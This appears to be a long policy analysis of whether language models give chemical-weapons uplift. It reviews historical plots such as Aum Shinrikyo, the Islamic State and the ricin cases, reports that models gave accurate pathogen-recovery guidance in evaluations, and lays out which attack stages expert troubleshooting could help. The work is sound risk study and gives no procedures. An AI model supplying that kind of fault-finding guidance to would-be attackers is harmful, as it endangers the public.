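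Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tried to measure something like this separately. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, asked non-experts to write plans for attacks. In the chemical part, the non-experts had completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in it. There were three groups of about 45 people each. One had only a search engine, another had a model from the start, and the third worked for a day with only the search engine and then revised its plans with a model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

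A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The chemical plans did not meet that standard. The revised plans improved on operational aspects, such as avoiding the police, but fell just short of the threshold. The experts found no gain in technical quality from either kind of help, even though the model's instruction was rated expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical cases in the same study. That rating makes Stewart's 2024 remark about a lack of specialist insight out of date.

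The study's design limits what it can show about fault-finding. No group revised its plans without a model, so some of the improvement may simply come from a second day's work. More importantly, no one carried out the plans, so the study measured something closer to editing. The model had no real fault to diagnose, such as dough that had failed to rise.

A series of innocent-looking questions is much harder to classify. Suppose the caller asks about flour, yeast and ovens on different days and never mentions a loaf. The baker would give each answer to anybody. If the caller chose the questions and assembled the answers himself, he supplied the plan and used the baker as a reference book. To do that, he had to know already roughly what baking involves, which a real beginner does not. If the baker guesses the caller's aim and starts suggesting the next question, he is giving guidance, even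 though each individual answer looks the same as before.

One therefore has to judge the whole exchange. Gupta and colleagues did so when they checked whether the model had given real technical instruction. They counted a conversation if at least one reply contained both a word typical of instructions, such as "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram". By that measure, 97.8 per cent of the model-assisted chemical plans involved instruction. A conversation about baking bread would also meet this test. The method can distinguish instruction from small talk, but not a recipe from guidance.

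Even the whole exchange may leave the purpose unclear. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. Help with a failed experiment has every feature of guidance, and almost all such help is legitimate, so one can't infer the purpose from these features alone. The same is true in chemistry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention accordingly ties its ban to purpose.

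The last case is the AI agent (unrelated to a chemical agent), a model connected to tools that let it search, send messages or place orders by itself. It can order supplies instead of telling the user to buy them. The definition of guidance includes acquisition, but the word fits badly here because the user has handed the task over. Stendall considered models that other software can call on as well as ordinary chatbots, and he wanted regulation of agents built for chemistry. An agent could save its user a lot of effort and spare them from having to understand each step, but its orders would still be subject to licensing and record-keeping. Alampara and colleagues point out that even where a model can propose a route to a nerve agent, the law tightly controls the supply of the starting chemicals. An online agent also cannot do the laboratory work unless it persuades or pays somebody to do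 it.

### A scale with one sharp step

Set side by side, the cases do not divide neatly into two.

| Kind of help | Fits one person's means | Answers follow-up questions | Finds faults | Raises unasked matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed protocol | No | No | No | General warnings only |
| Protocol with a fault table | No | No | Foreseen faults only | General warnings only |
| One plan for one person | Yes, once | No | No | Possibly |
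| Fault-finding for someone with a recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Run of separate questions | Only as far as the person explains | Yes | Possibly | Rarely |
| AI agent acting online | Yes | Yes | In its own online work | Often |

Recipes and guidance are better described as two ends of a scale than as separate categories, though even a scale is a simplification, since help can be strong in one feature and weak in another. Help is closer to full guidance the more its content depends on the person. Let *x* be the person's situation at the start and *h* be everything they have reported since. A recipe depends on neither, a plan for one kitchen depends on *x*, and full guidance depends on both and changes whenever *h* does.

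The sharp change comes with *h*, when the person can report back to the helper. Until then, the helper has to foresee every difficulty, and a long enough document could in principle do the same job. With reports, the helper only has to recognise a difficulty that has already occurred, which is usually far easier. An outside observer can easily miss this change, because the first answer in a month of help can be identical to a recipe.

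## What stopped or limited past chemical attacks

Telling an adviser about a failure helps only if advice can fix what went wrong. Past attempts to use chemical weapons give some idea of when advice could have helped. The groups behind them ranged from a rich cult with its own chemists to a few men in Sydney taking instructions from abroad, and they ran into problems at different stages.

### Aum Shinrikyo

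Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school in the 1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world would soon end and that only true believers would survive. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025), he drew doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities into his inner circle, and eventually plotted to overthrow the government and hasten the end of the world.

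Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than most violent groups. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a US staff report written seven months after the Tokyo attack, cites Japanese government estimates that the cult's assets were worth over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. The cult was organised like a government, with 24 ministries and departments. Its science ministry reportedly had over 300 members, some of them skilled scientists. The chief scientist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and had reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

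Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult sprayed a bacterial toxin at several sites in 1990 and released anthrax over a neighbourhood in 1993, without injuring anyone. Serious chemical work began in 1993, when the cult bought a remote property in Western Australia, where it tested sarin. It also built a plant near Mount Fuji, disguised as a shrine and designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. The plant went out of service after an accident in the summer of 1994, and the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart it.

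The cult's first deadly attack came on 27 June 1994, when members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They targeted a building where three judges lived, because the cult expected to lose a property case before them. The second came on 20 March 1995, when five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The Senate staff learned that sympathisers in the armed forces had warned the cult of a police raid planned for that day, and that the cult attacked because of the warning.

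Published casualty figures differ, mainly because people counted at different times and for different purposes. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, an official Japanese account, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, where the injury figure is the number of people who received payments under a law for victims of the cult's crimes. For Matsumoto, it gives 8 dead and 140 injured, based on trial records. ABC News reports that a fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020 after years of severe illness, and Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026) accordingly gives 14 dead and over 6,000 injured. Older accounts that mention a dozen deaths are out of date.

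By the latest count, the two attacks killed 22 people. In Tokyo, more than 400 people were injured for each one who died. Tucker judged in *Toxic Terror* that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more. Deaths are an incomplete measure of the harm, though. Japan Today reports a recent survey of 323 people affected by the Tokyo attack, in which 26 per cent of the survivors said they still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

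### Why Aum fell short of its aims

The fullest account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Danzig's team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Their summary, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), describes the biological programme as a failure and the chemical one as more capable than the subway attack alone would suggest.

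The cult had little trouble finding a method. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted in 1995 that recipes for weapons of mass destruction were readily available in the open literature and, by then, on the internet. One of the cult's doctors and his wife travelled to the United States to collect documents on the use of sarin. A chatbot might have made that trip unnecessary, but it would have given Tsuchiya little information that he could not find and understand himself.

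At the launch of the study, Danzig explained why Aum's chemical work had gone better than its biological work. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." Danzig made training a condition, so his remark does not mean that a recipe is enough, as people sometimes assume. The training also has to be in the right field, as it was for Aum's chemists but not for its lead biologist, a virologist who knew little about producing dangerous bacteria.

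Materials were not much of an obstacle either. The study found that the cult could buy what it needed openly. The Senate staff reported that some American companies grew suspicious of the cult's orders and that certain sales fell through, but other companies asked too few questions. Aum was also operating before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and, according to a David Ignatius column that Wittes quotes, no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas at the time. Japan has since outlawed producing and possessing sarin. A group trying to repeat the programme today would probably find it harder to get materials than Aum did.

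Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made enough sarin for two attacks but never reached the output the plant was designed for. Accidents kept happening but, according to the summary, did not deter the cult. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes much of the engineering trouble to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Danzig's team likewise found that the hierarchy gave power over the programmes to people with poor judgement. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

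Better advice would not have fixed the cult's bad management, and an adviser who heard only the exaggerated reports would have given bad advice. The failure to recruit Russian engineers was different, because the cult had a specific technical problem and knew what kind of expert it needed but could not get one. An adviser able to diagnose faults in a chemical plant might have helped, although an industrial plant is hard to repair from a distance.

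Delivery limited the harm more clearly than any earlier stage. Danzig's team concluded that the cult had struggled to spread its chemical and biological agents effectively, and that other groups probably would too. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) also attributes the relatively low death toll in Tokyo to unsophisticated delivery.

The cult's secrecy was only partly successful, and it limited the weapons programme. According to Ignatius's column, the police already had evidence before the subway attack that the cult was making chemical weapons, and they had planned a raid. A small circle of leaders did most of the important work, which made the programme easier to hide but cut it off from skilled members outside the circle. Danzig's team expected other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skilled help. A language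 model could ease that choice, since a group can consult one without telling another person about the plan. This is one of the better historical reasons to worry about guidance, because even a large organisation with plenty of scientists lacked a way to get advice without revealing its plans to more people.

The police pursued Aum laxly, but even occasional or expected police action disrupted the cult's work, and it shelved its weapons programmes several times. But Aum kept trying despite repeated failures, and Danzig's team concluded that a record of failures may be a warning that a group will eventually succeed.

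### The Islamic State and its predecessor

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, from which the Islamic State later grew, used industrially produced chlorine instead of making its own agent. According to *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018), the group carried out about 20 chlorine attacks between October 2006 and June 2007, and one incident exposed as many as 300 civilians. The group needed no recipe, but it could not turn the chlorine into an effective weapon. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, said that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. American forces also worked to secure chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of those involved.

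The Islamic State had much better conditions for production. In 2014 it took over large parts of Iraq and Syria, including the city of Mosul, and at one point it could tax a population larger than New York's. Because it was the local authority, it didn't need to hide a laboratory from the police. The Atlantic Council's *FACTBOX* reports that in 2015 American and Iraqi officials said the group was recruiting experts and setting up a branch for chemical weapons research.

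*The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) calls the Islamic State the first non-state group to develop a banned chemical warfare agent and combine it with a projectile. The agent was mustard, a blistering agent that armies used in the First World War. But the group's version was weak, and the European Leadership Network says that at least 76 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017 caused relatively few casualties. It attributes this to how few members had the advanced knowledge to make anything more dangerous.

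If this explanation is right, the case gives some support to the concern about guidance. The Islamic State had space, money and freedom to operate, but too few skilled people, and a capable model might have supplied some of the missing expertise. The Spokesman-Review's *IS chemical weapons capability degraded* (2017) reports an assessment by the analysis company IHS Markit that the siege of Mosul and air strikes on specialists had greatly reduced the group's ability to produce chemical weapons. The company had recorded only one alleged use in Syria so far that year, compared with 13 in the previous six months. Printed instructions are easy to copy and would have survived the strikes, so the setback suggests that the group depended on particular people and a particular place. A model could partly replace a dead specialist but could not make up for the loss of Mosul. Because the siege and the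 strikes happened together, we can't tell from these numbers which mattered more.

Binder and colleagues suggest instead that the group did not care very much about chemical weapons. Its propaganda seemed never to mention them, and they saw no apparent improvement in its delivery methods, whereas al-Qaeda in Iraq had refined its own over a few months. They acknowledge that confirming this would take secret intelligence or a large body of the group's own records. If they are right, poor results came partly from low effort, and better advice would have made less difference. Both explanations could be true, since a group that gets disappointing results from a weapon has less reason to invest in it.

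The Islamic State appears to have abandoned chemical weapons production after it lost Mosul in June 2017, although US intelligence believed it had set up a new chemical weapons cell in the Euphrates valley. Few other groups have had so much territory to work in, and lone individuals have none.

### The Sydney plot

The nearest human parallel to guidance from a model is a plot in Sydney in July 2017. An Islamic State organiser abroad directed a small group of men who had no relevant training. After they failed to get a bomb onto a passenger plane, he instructed them in making a device to release a toxic gas.

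According to the European Leadership Network, the Islamic State securely sent instructions for making toxic chemicals over the internet and smuggled materials, including explosives, into Australia without detection. Police arrested the men at the end of July, about two weeks after the attempt on the plane. The men had begun to gather what they needed for the gas device, but in the days after the arrests, before any court had heard the evidence, the Australian Federal Police said they were a long way from having one that worked. In 2019 juries convicted two brothers, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, of conspiring to prepare a terrorist attack.

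The coaching got untrained men started but did not get them to a working chemical weapon. The arrests ended their attempt after only two weeks, so the case doesn't show how much remote guidance can achieve. Nobody knows whether the men would have succeeded in two months, given up, or poisoned themselves.

Unlike a language model, the organiser could also have materials sent, and because he belonged to a movement that the men supported, he could press them to continue when they might have lost their nerve. However, a current model probably offers much more chemistry knowledge than most terrorist organisers, and it is available at any hour. It also removes the need to message a middleman, and European Leadership Network points out that messages about dangerous chemicals can expose plotters to the police.

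### Online manuals and ricin

Extremists have circulated written instructions for decades, so comparing the number of manuals with the number of successful attacks is a rough test of the concern about recipes. Much of the record is about ricin, a plant poison, and we can learn only a little from it about nerve agents, which chemists make in a completely different way.

The case that most worries the European Leadership Network is from Cologne in 2018. Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State, had no prior expertise but produced ricin at home using online tutorials. Islamic State supporters were spreading videos and manuals about the poison on Telegram. Police arrested him before he could use it, and a German court convicted him in 2020. The European Leadership Network sees the case as proof that an untrained individual can make a biological weapon from tutorials alone. That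 is fair in law, but in practice he had only produced the poison and had not yet tried to deliver it to anyone.

Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made crude preparations of very low purity. A state intelligence service almost certainly carried out the best-known ricin killing, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978.

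These plots may have failed for at least two reasons. The instructions may have been good enough but the people following them unskilled, which would mean that recipes add little without skill. Or the manuals may have been poor, in which case a model that corrected them could make a real difference. The record cannot settle the question, because hardly anyone has published a comparison of what the plotters read with what they did. Written instructions have greatly helped some determined people make explosives, including the Norwegian attacker of 2011. Ricin is also poorly suited to mass killing regardless of who makes it, so even a flawless recipe would not have turned most of these plots into disasters.

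### The Gujarat case and the use of chatbots

In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up what they described as another ricin plot. The main suspect was a China-trained doctor from Hyderabad. According to Alexe, he and two younger accomplices allegedly turned his flat into a makeshift laboratory on the instructions of a handler from the Islamic State's Afghan branch. He allegedly planned to poison large numbers of people in Indian cities. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin. This account is the police's case and not a court's finding.

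The case is unusual because the doctor reportedly used a chatbot. Alexe cites an assessment by a company called Indago Technologies, according to which the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to research chemicals and possible suppliers. If true, this is an early example of a plotter turning to AI for help with a toxin. However, Alexe's account is secondhand and does not include what the chatbot answered or whether the doctor acted on it.

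Even if accurate, the report is weak evidence of uplift. The doctor was using search engines for the same purpose, so the chatbot may have added nothing to what he could already find. A list of sellers is also much less useful than sustained help with a failing process. He had a medical education and allegedly a human handler, but still had no usable toxin when the police arrived. As in Sydney, nobody knows what he would have achieved with more time.

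Other violent groups have gone further with AI, though with conventional weapons. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published findings from interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but she reported no work on chemical weapons. The findings weaken the argument that terrorists would not think to ask a model for practical help, and they are consistent with the view that most groups will ask about the weapons they already use.

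### The cases set against the stages of an attack

The table lists what is known of each case. Entries for Gujarat are allegations.

| Case | Knowledge of a method | Materials | Production | Delivery | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1993–95 | Trained chemists, published sources | Mostly on open sale; some sellers backed out | Enough for two attacks; large plant out of service | Crude; the clearest limit on deaths | Partial; police had evidence and planned a raid before Tokyo; secrecy limited access to skills |
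| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | No synthesis needed | Industrial chlorine | None needed | Explosions killed people, apparently not the chlorine | US forces killed or captured many members |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Enough for weaker agents | Available in its territory | Low-grade mustard; ended with the loss of Mosul | Unsophisticated, no apparent improvement | Little need to hide; exposed to air strikes |
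| Sydney, 2017 | Supplied by an organiser abroad | Partly gathered | No working device | Not reached | Failed; arrests |
| Cologne, 2018 | Online tutorials | Obtained | Some ricin | Not reached | Failed; arrests |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Handler, search engines, reportedly a chatbot | Some raw material | Toxin reportedly not isolated | Not reached | Failed; arrests |

Delivery problems limited the three groups that carried out attacks, and arrests stopped the other three plots before any attack. A missing recipe does not appear to have been the decisive obstacle in any of the six cases. Where groups did lack expertise, as with Aum's idle plant and the Islamic State's weak mustard, the problems arose after someone had found a method.

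Six cases are very few, and the first two rows on Iraq list attacks by successive forms of the same organisation. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, on the cult's biological programme, also notes how little there is to analyse. Danzig's team spent years studying a single group and had access to the people responsible, but still found many gaps in its understanding.

The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a plot usually becomes known only when someone carries out an attack or the police find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people set out to make a chemical weapon. Sixty give up unnoticed, the police catch 35, and five carry out an attack. The police stopped 35 of the 40 publicly known plots, or 88 per cent, so anyone studying only those would conclude that detection is the main barrier, even though 60 of the 100 people gave up without being detected.

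People who search for a recipe, fail to find one they trust and lose interest leave no case to study, because they have bought nothing and told nobody. Their absence from the table is therefore weak evidence that lacking a recipe never stops anyone. People who have a recipe but give up after a few failed attempts at home are nearly as hard to see, and patient guidance might have kept them going.

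## Whether written advice can replace hands-on skill

People who give up after a few failed attempts have usually read what to do but lack practical skill, including tacit knowledge. Many specialists regard the need for tacit knowledge as the main protection against chemical and biological weapons because they believe no chatbot can pass it on. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "tacit" means.

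### What people mean by tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, he argued that science relies on both explicit methods and know-how that scientists absorb from traditions, learned practices and unstated standards. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because most people who can ride could not explain how they do it.

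Harry Collins, a sociologist, came to the subject through lasers. In the early 1970s he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he thought it was more like learning a language than collecting facts. Much later, Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not.
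- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins writes that relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It may go unsaid because someone is keeping a secret, or because an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Until somebody says it, the learner can get it only by spending time with a person who has it. Much of what the laser builders had to learn was of this kind, but they could not have known that, because all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to a learner and usually occur together. Collins admits that he had mixed up the three kinds in all his earlier work.

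He thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. The words "in principle" are important for bodily skills. A physicist can write down the equations for how a bicycle stays upright, but a child who memorised them would still fall off.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known work applying the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if weapons designers stopped work and left no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

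Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the Soviet bomb. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recount that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave the work top priority, and the designers set out simply to copy the American bomb. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to build it, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

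Missing skill is only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which would have been slow even with perfect instructions. The British delay is a little awkward for the theory too. If tacit knowledge lives in people, a country that got some of the people back should have had an advantage. (Perhaps it did, and would otherwise have been slower still.)

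Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a credible one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody asked them to build it. Together with the Soviet delay, this suggests that public knowledge can help capable people make much progress on a design, but that they may lack the skill to build it.

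MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that nothing in their research ruled out people who were prepared to take short cuts putting together a crude device reasonably quickly. This concession matters more for terrorism than their main thesis, because a violent group may be satisfied with a crude device. They also wrote that a person with only book knowledge would fail at a delicate experiment at first and learn, "if at all, only slowly and painfully". That leaves room for learning by trial and error, which an adviser might speed up.

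In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) made a similar case about terrorists. He distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can hold, from *mētis*, practical knowledge that comes from experience. He disputed the common belief that the internet had made training camps unnecessary, arguing that online material is a poor source of *mētis*. His argument fits the poor record of ricin plots, though bad manuals could also explain that record. He was also writing about material that could not answer a reader's questions.

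### The argument that models cannot help

Applied to language models, the case runs as follows:

1. Producing a chemical or biological weapon takes tacit knowledge.
2. Text cannot carry tacit knowledge.
3. A language model gives its user only text.
4. Therefore a language model cannot supply what the user is missing.

The argument that written advice cannot replace hands-on skill rests on two claims: production takes tacit knowledge, and text cannot carry tacit knowledge. It works only if "tacit knowledge" means the same thing in both. The evidence for the first claim comes from cases like the Soviet bomb, which probably involved a mix of all the kinds of tacit knowledge Collins describes. The second claim is true of physical skills such as balance but false of things that people have merely left unsaid. If most of what a novice lacks is merely unsaid, a text that spells it out will supply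 it.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a common definition of tacit knowledge, by Spinardi and MacKenzie, as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition groups knowledge that nobody has written down with knowledge that perhaps nobody can. The difference doesn't matter for a library, since books contain neither kind, but it matters a great deal for an adviser that can write something new in reply to a question, because the adviser might be able to supply the first kind.

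Even if a model cannot convey tacit knowledge, its advice could help a lot by reducing how many times someone fails while learning through practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of ending the project because the person gets hurt, gets caught or runs out of materials. Someone who has to fail 15 times before learning the work has a 21 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.9^15). If good advice cuts the failures to five, the chance rises to 59 per cent.

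### The Norwegian attacker of 2011

In a paper that RAND, an American research institute, published in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey dispute the premise that production needs tacit knowledge. They wrote in a June 2025 draft that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" it does for biological weapons. The summary of the final version is a little softer and challenges the importance of such knowledge.

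Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive and built a bomb in 2011. He worked alone, had no scientific training and relied heavily on online sources. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises their chapter-long account. He completed every stage from planning to a working device, but besides following written instructions he had to work around practical constraints, choose between alternatives and repeatedly fix unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. It is hard to know how to measure this, since long processes and delicate ones are difficult in different ways.

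The case refutes the strong claim that an untrained person cannot do demanding chemistry without a teacher, but it does not show that the man needed no skill. He kept fixing problems, and so acquired skill by the slow method that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. His is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded.

He also had no language model, so his case is evidence of what people can do without one. If someone that determined could manage with the internet alone, a model might have saved him time but could not have been essential. A model might make more difference to someone who would have given up after the third failure.

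Brent and McKelvey had to argue from chemistry to biology. The step from an explosive to a chemical agent is shorter because making either involves chemical synthesis, but there are still important differences. The maker of an explosive can tell fairly easily whether it works. This is harder to tell safely with a toxic agent, and a small leak may poison the maker, so learning from failure is harder and more dangerous. A bomb also does its harm where it goes off, while an attacker has to spread a chemical agent, and delivery was the clearest limit on Aum Shinrikyo. The Norwegian case therefore provides some evidence about producing a chemical agent but very little about attacking anyone with it.

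### What a model could put into words

A model can help most with unsaid knowledge. One author may think a point too obvious to mention while another explains it in a thesis or in a reply to a student, and a model's training text may include both. A model can also ask about things the user has not mentioned, which remedies mismatched saliences. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of written questions for testing models on hazardous knowledge. In discussing the biology questions, it counts the knowledge needed to troubleshoot laboratory experiments as a type of tacit knowledge. But if a written question can test such knowledge, a written answer can probably convey it.

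Brent and McKelvey go further. They break technical work down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a model can describe these in words. They held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is good evidence of what models can say but weaker evidence of what a novice could do, because the people asking the questions could recognize a correct answer. Models have improved since then, which strengthens the claim about what they can describe but doesn't give users hands-on skill.

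Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks this approach only removes the problem by redefining it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side, but argues that some of what they know is unconscious. A person may do something essential to an experiment without being aware of it, and so could never mention it to a colleague or write it down for a model to learn from. She adds that teams hold knowledge that no single member fully has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up.

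Her main example is Soviet anthrax. A production site in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to the site took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

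This is strong evidence against relying on recipes, since a state facility with a detailed protocol could not make it work. What the case implies about guidance is less clear, because the visitors presumably both answered questions and showed people what to do, and nobody knows how much they could have achieved by telephone. A capable remote adviser could have replaced much of their help if it was mostly talk, but not if it was mostly demonstration. It is also unclear whether advice alone could have handled the adaptation to local conditions. A model can suggest adjustments that a printed protocol cannot, if the user describes the site well enough, but someone still has to try them out. The five-year figure comes from large-scale production of a living organism and should not be applied to small-scale chemistry.

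Team knowledge probably matters less to a person working alone on a small quantity, whose task is simpler, than to anything like an industrial plant. Collins's example of society's collective knowledge was language, and language models now write fluently although nobody gave them a full set of rules. So software may pick up from enough text even what people cannot spell out. Collins would not call that knowledge, since he holds that machines do not share human social life, but the distinction may not matter to a user who wants a useful answer.

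### Practised hands and trained senses

A written description cannot give someone steady hands, and a model cannot smell or touch what is on the bench. A model can sometimes replace a judgement with a simple test, as the retired baker did when he told his caller to stretch a piece of dough. Collins also uses the example of a master baker, much of whose work a machine could do. He thinks a machine could not judge how much variation in the finished product is acceptable, because that depends on what other people will accept. This obstacle hardly applies to an attacker, who has no customers to satisfy.

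Trained senses may also matter less with highly toxic chemicals than in a bakery, because smelling a nerve agent is dangerous. Professional chemists rely on instruments for much of this work, and a user can type the readings into a chat. But a person working at home is unlikely to have good instruments or to know whether a reading makes sense, so a model's ability to interpret readings may not help them much.

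### When the user does not notice the fault

Advice about a fault helps only if the user notices the fault, describes it properly, gets a correct diagnosis and carries out the remedy. Suppose these steps have a 50, 80, 90 and 70 per cent chance of success, which gives about a 25 per cent chance that all four succeed. Making the model's diagnosis perfect raises that only to 28 per cent, while raising the chance of noticing to 90 per cent raises it to 45 per cent. In this invented example, the user's own steps account for most of the remaining difficulty, and a better model can reduce it only by prompting the user to look in the right place.

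The advice may also be wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Some errors cause a step to fail visibly. The worst errors for a would-be poisoner produce something that only looks right, because there is no visible failure to report.

Photographs help mainly with description. Bajema and Zarka argue that AI can directly affect weapons work only where someone has automated part of the work or turned it into data, and a camera turns some bench work into data. A user who can't describe a strange colour can send a picture of it, so the assumption that models work only with text needs revising. But a photograph shows only what the user thought to capture, at a single moment, and it does not record smell or firmness.

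A model that can see video could in principle watch the user's hands and correct their technique, but the user would still have to practise. People can already watch demonstration videos without a model, so the gain would come from the correction, which requires the model to spot small errors of movement reliably.

Automation could remove the need for hands-on skill. OPCW's scientific advisers warn that linking AI to automated laboratories could reduce dependence on tacit human expertise, and that remote access could change the outward signs of chemical weapons work. Most such laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but the equipment is becoming more modular and easier to buy. Replacing tacit skill with automation fits Collins's view that building a machine is one way to make knowledge explicit. Automation threatens the skill barrier more than a better explanation would, though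 someone using another organisation's laboratory would have to get past its staff and checks.

### Whether chemistry needs less skill

Much of the argument over skill concerns nuclear and biological weapons, and chemistry may well be more forgiving than biology. Living organisms can die, change or become contaminated, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the American and Soviet biological programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve. Because chemicals do not grow or catch infections, two people who really do use the same materials in the same way should get much the same result, and a written description should therefore convey more of what a person needs to know. Danzig reflects this difference when he remarks that trained people can follow the recipe, although the OPCW's advisers put tacit knowledge first among the obstacles to illicit production.

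Bajema and Zarka titled their chapter on AI and chemical weapons "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". That view could hold whether production takes little tacit knowledge or a lot. If it takes little, a chemist with a published method already has most of what is needed, and a model adds little. If it depends mainly on hands-on skill, a model can explain the work but the user may still be unable to do it. Guidance can add the most between these extremes, where a novice mainly lacks the details that written methods leave out and help working out what went wrong. Nobody has shown how much of chemical weapons production falls in this middle range, partly because most laboratory trials with novices have used biological tasks.

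## How much each kind of help changes the chance of an attack

An attacker has to do more than make the agent, so even flawless laboratory advice would not turn every attempt into an attack. Simple arithmetic shows how much difference a recipe or guidance could make and which facts that depends on, but nobody has measured most of them for chemical weapons.

### Attempts, success and harm

Risk analysts often divide expected harm into three parts:

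expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They compare the harm with a model to the harm without one, so a model can add to the total harm by increasing the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage per success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also about cyberattacks, splits the number of attempts into how many people would try and how often each would try in a year.

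Uplift usually refers to the chance of success. An attacker has to get through every stage, so that chance is a product:

chance of success = method × materials × production × delivery.

Each factor is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has completed the ones before it. Getting caught counts as failing the stage where it happens. The product of these factors is therefore exact, even if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

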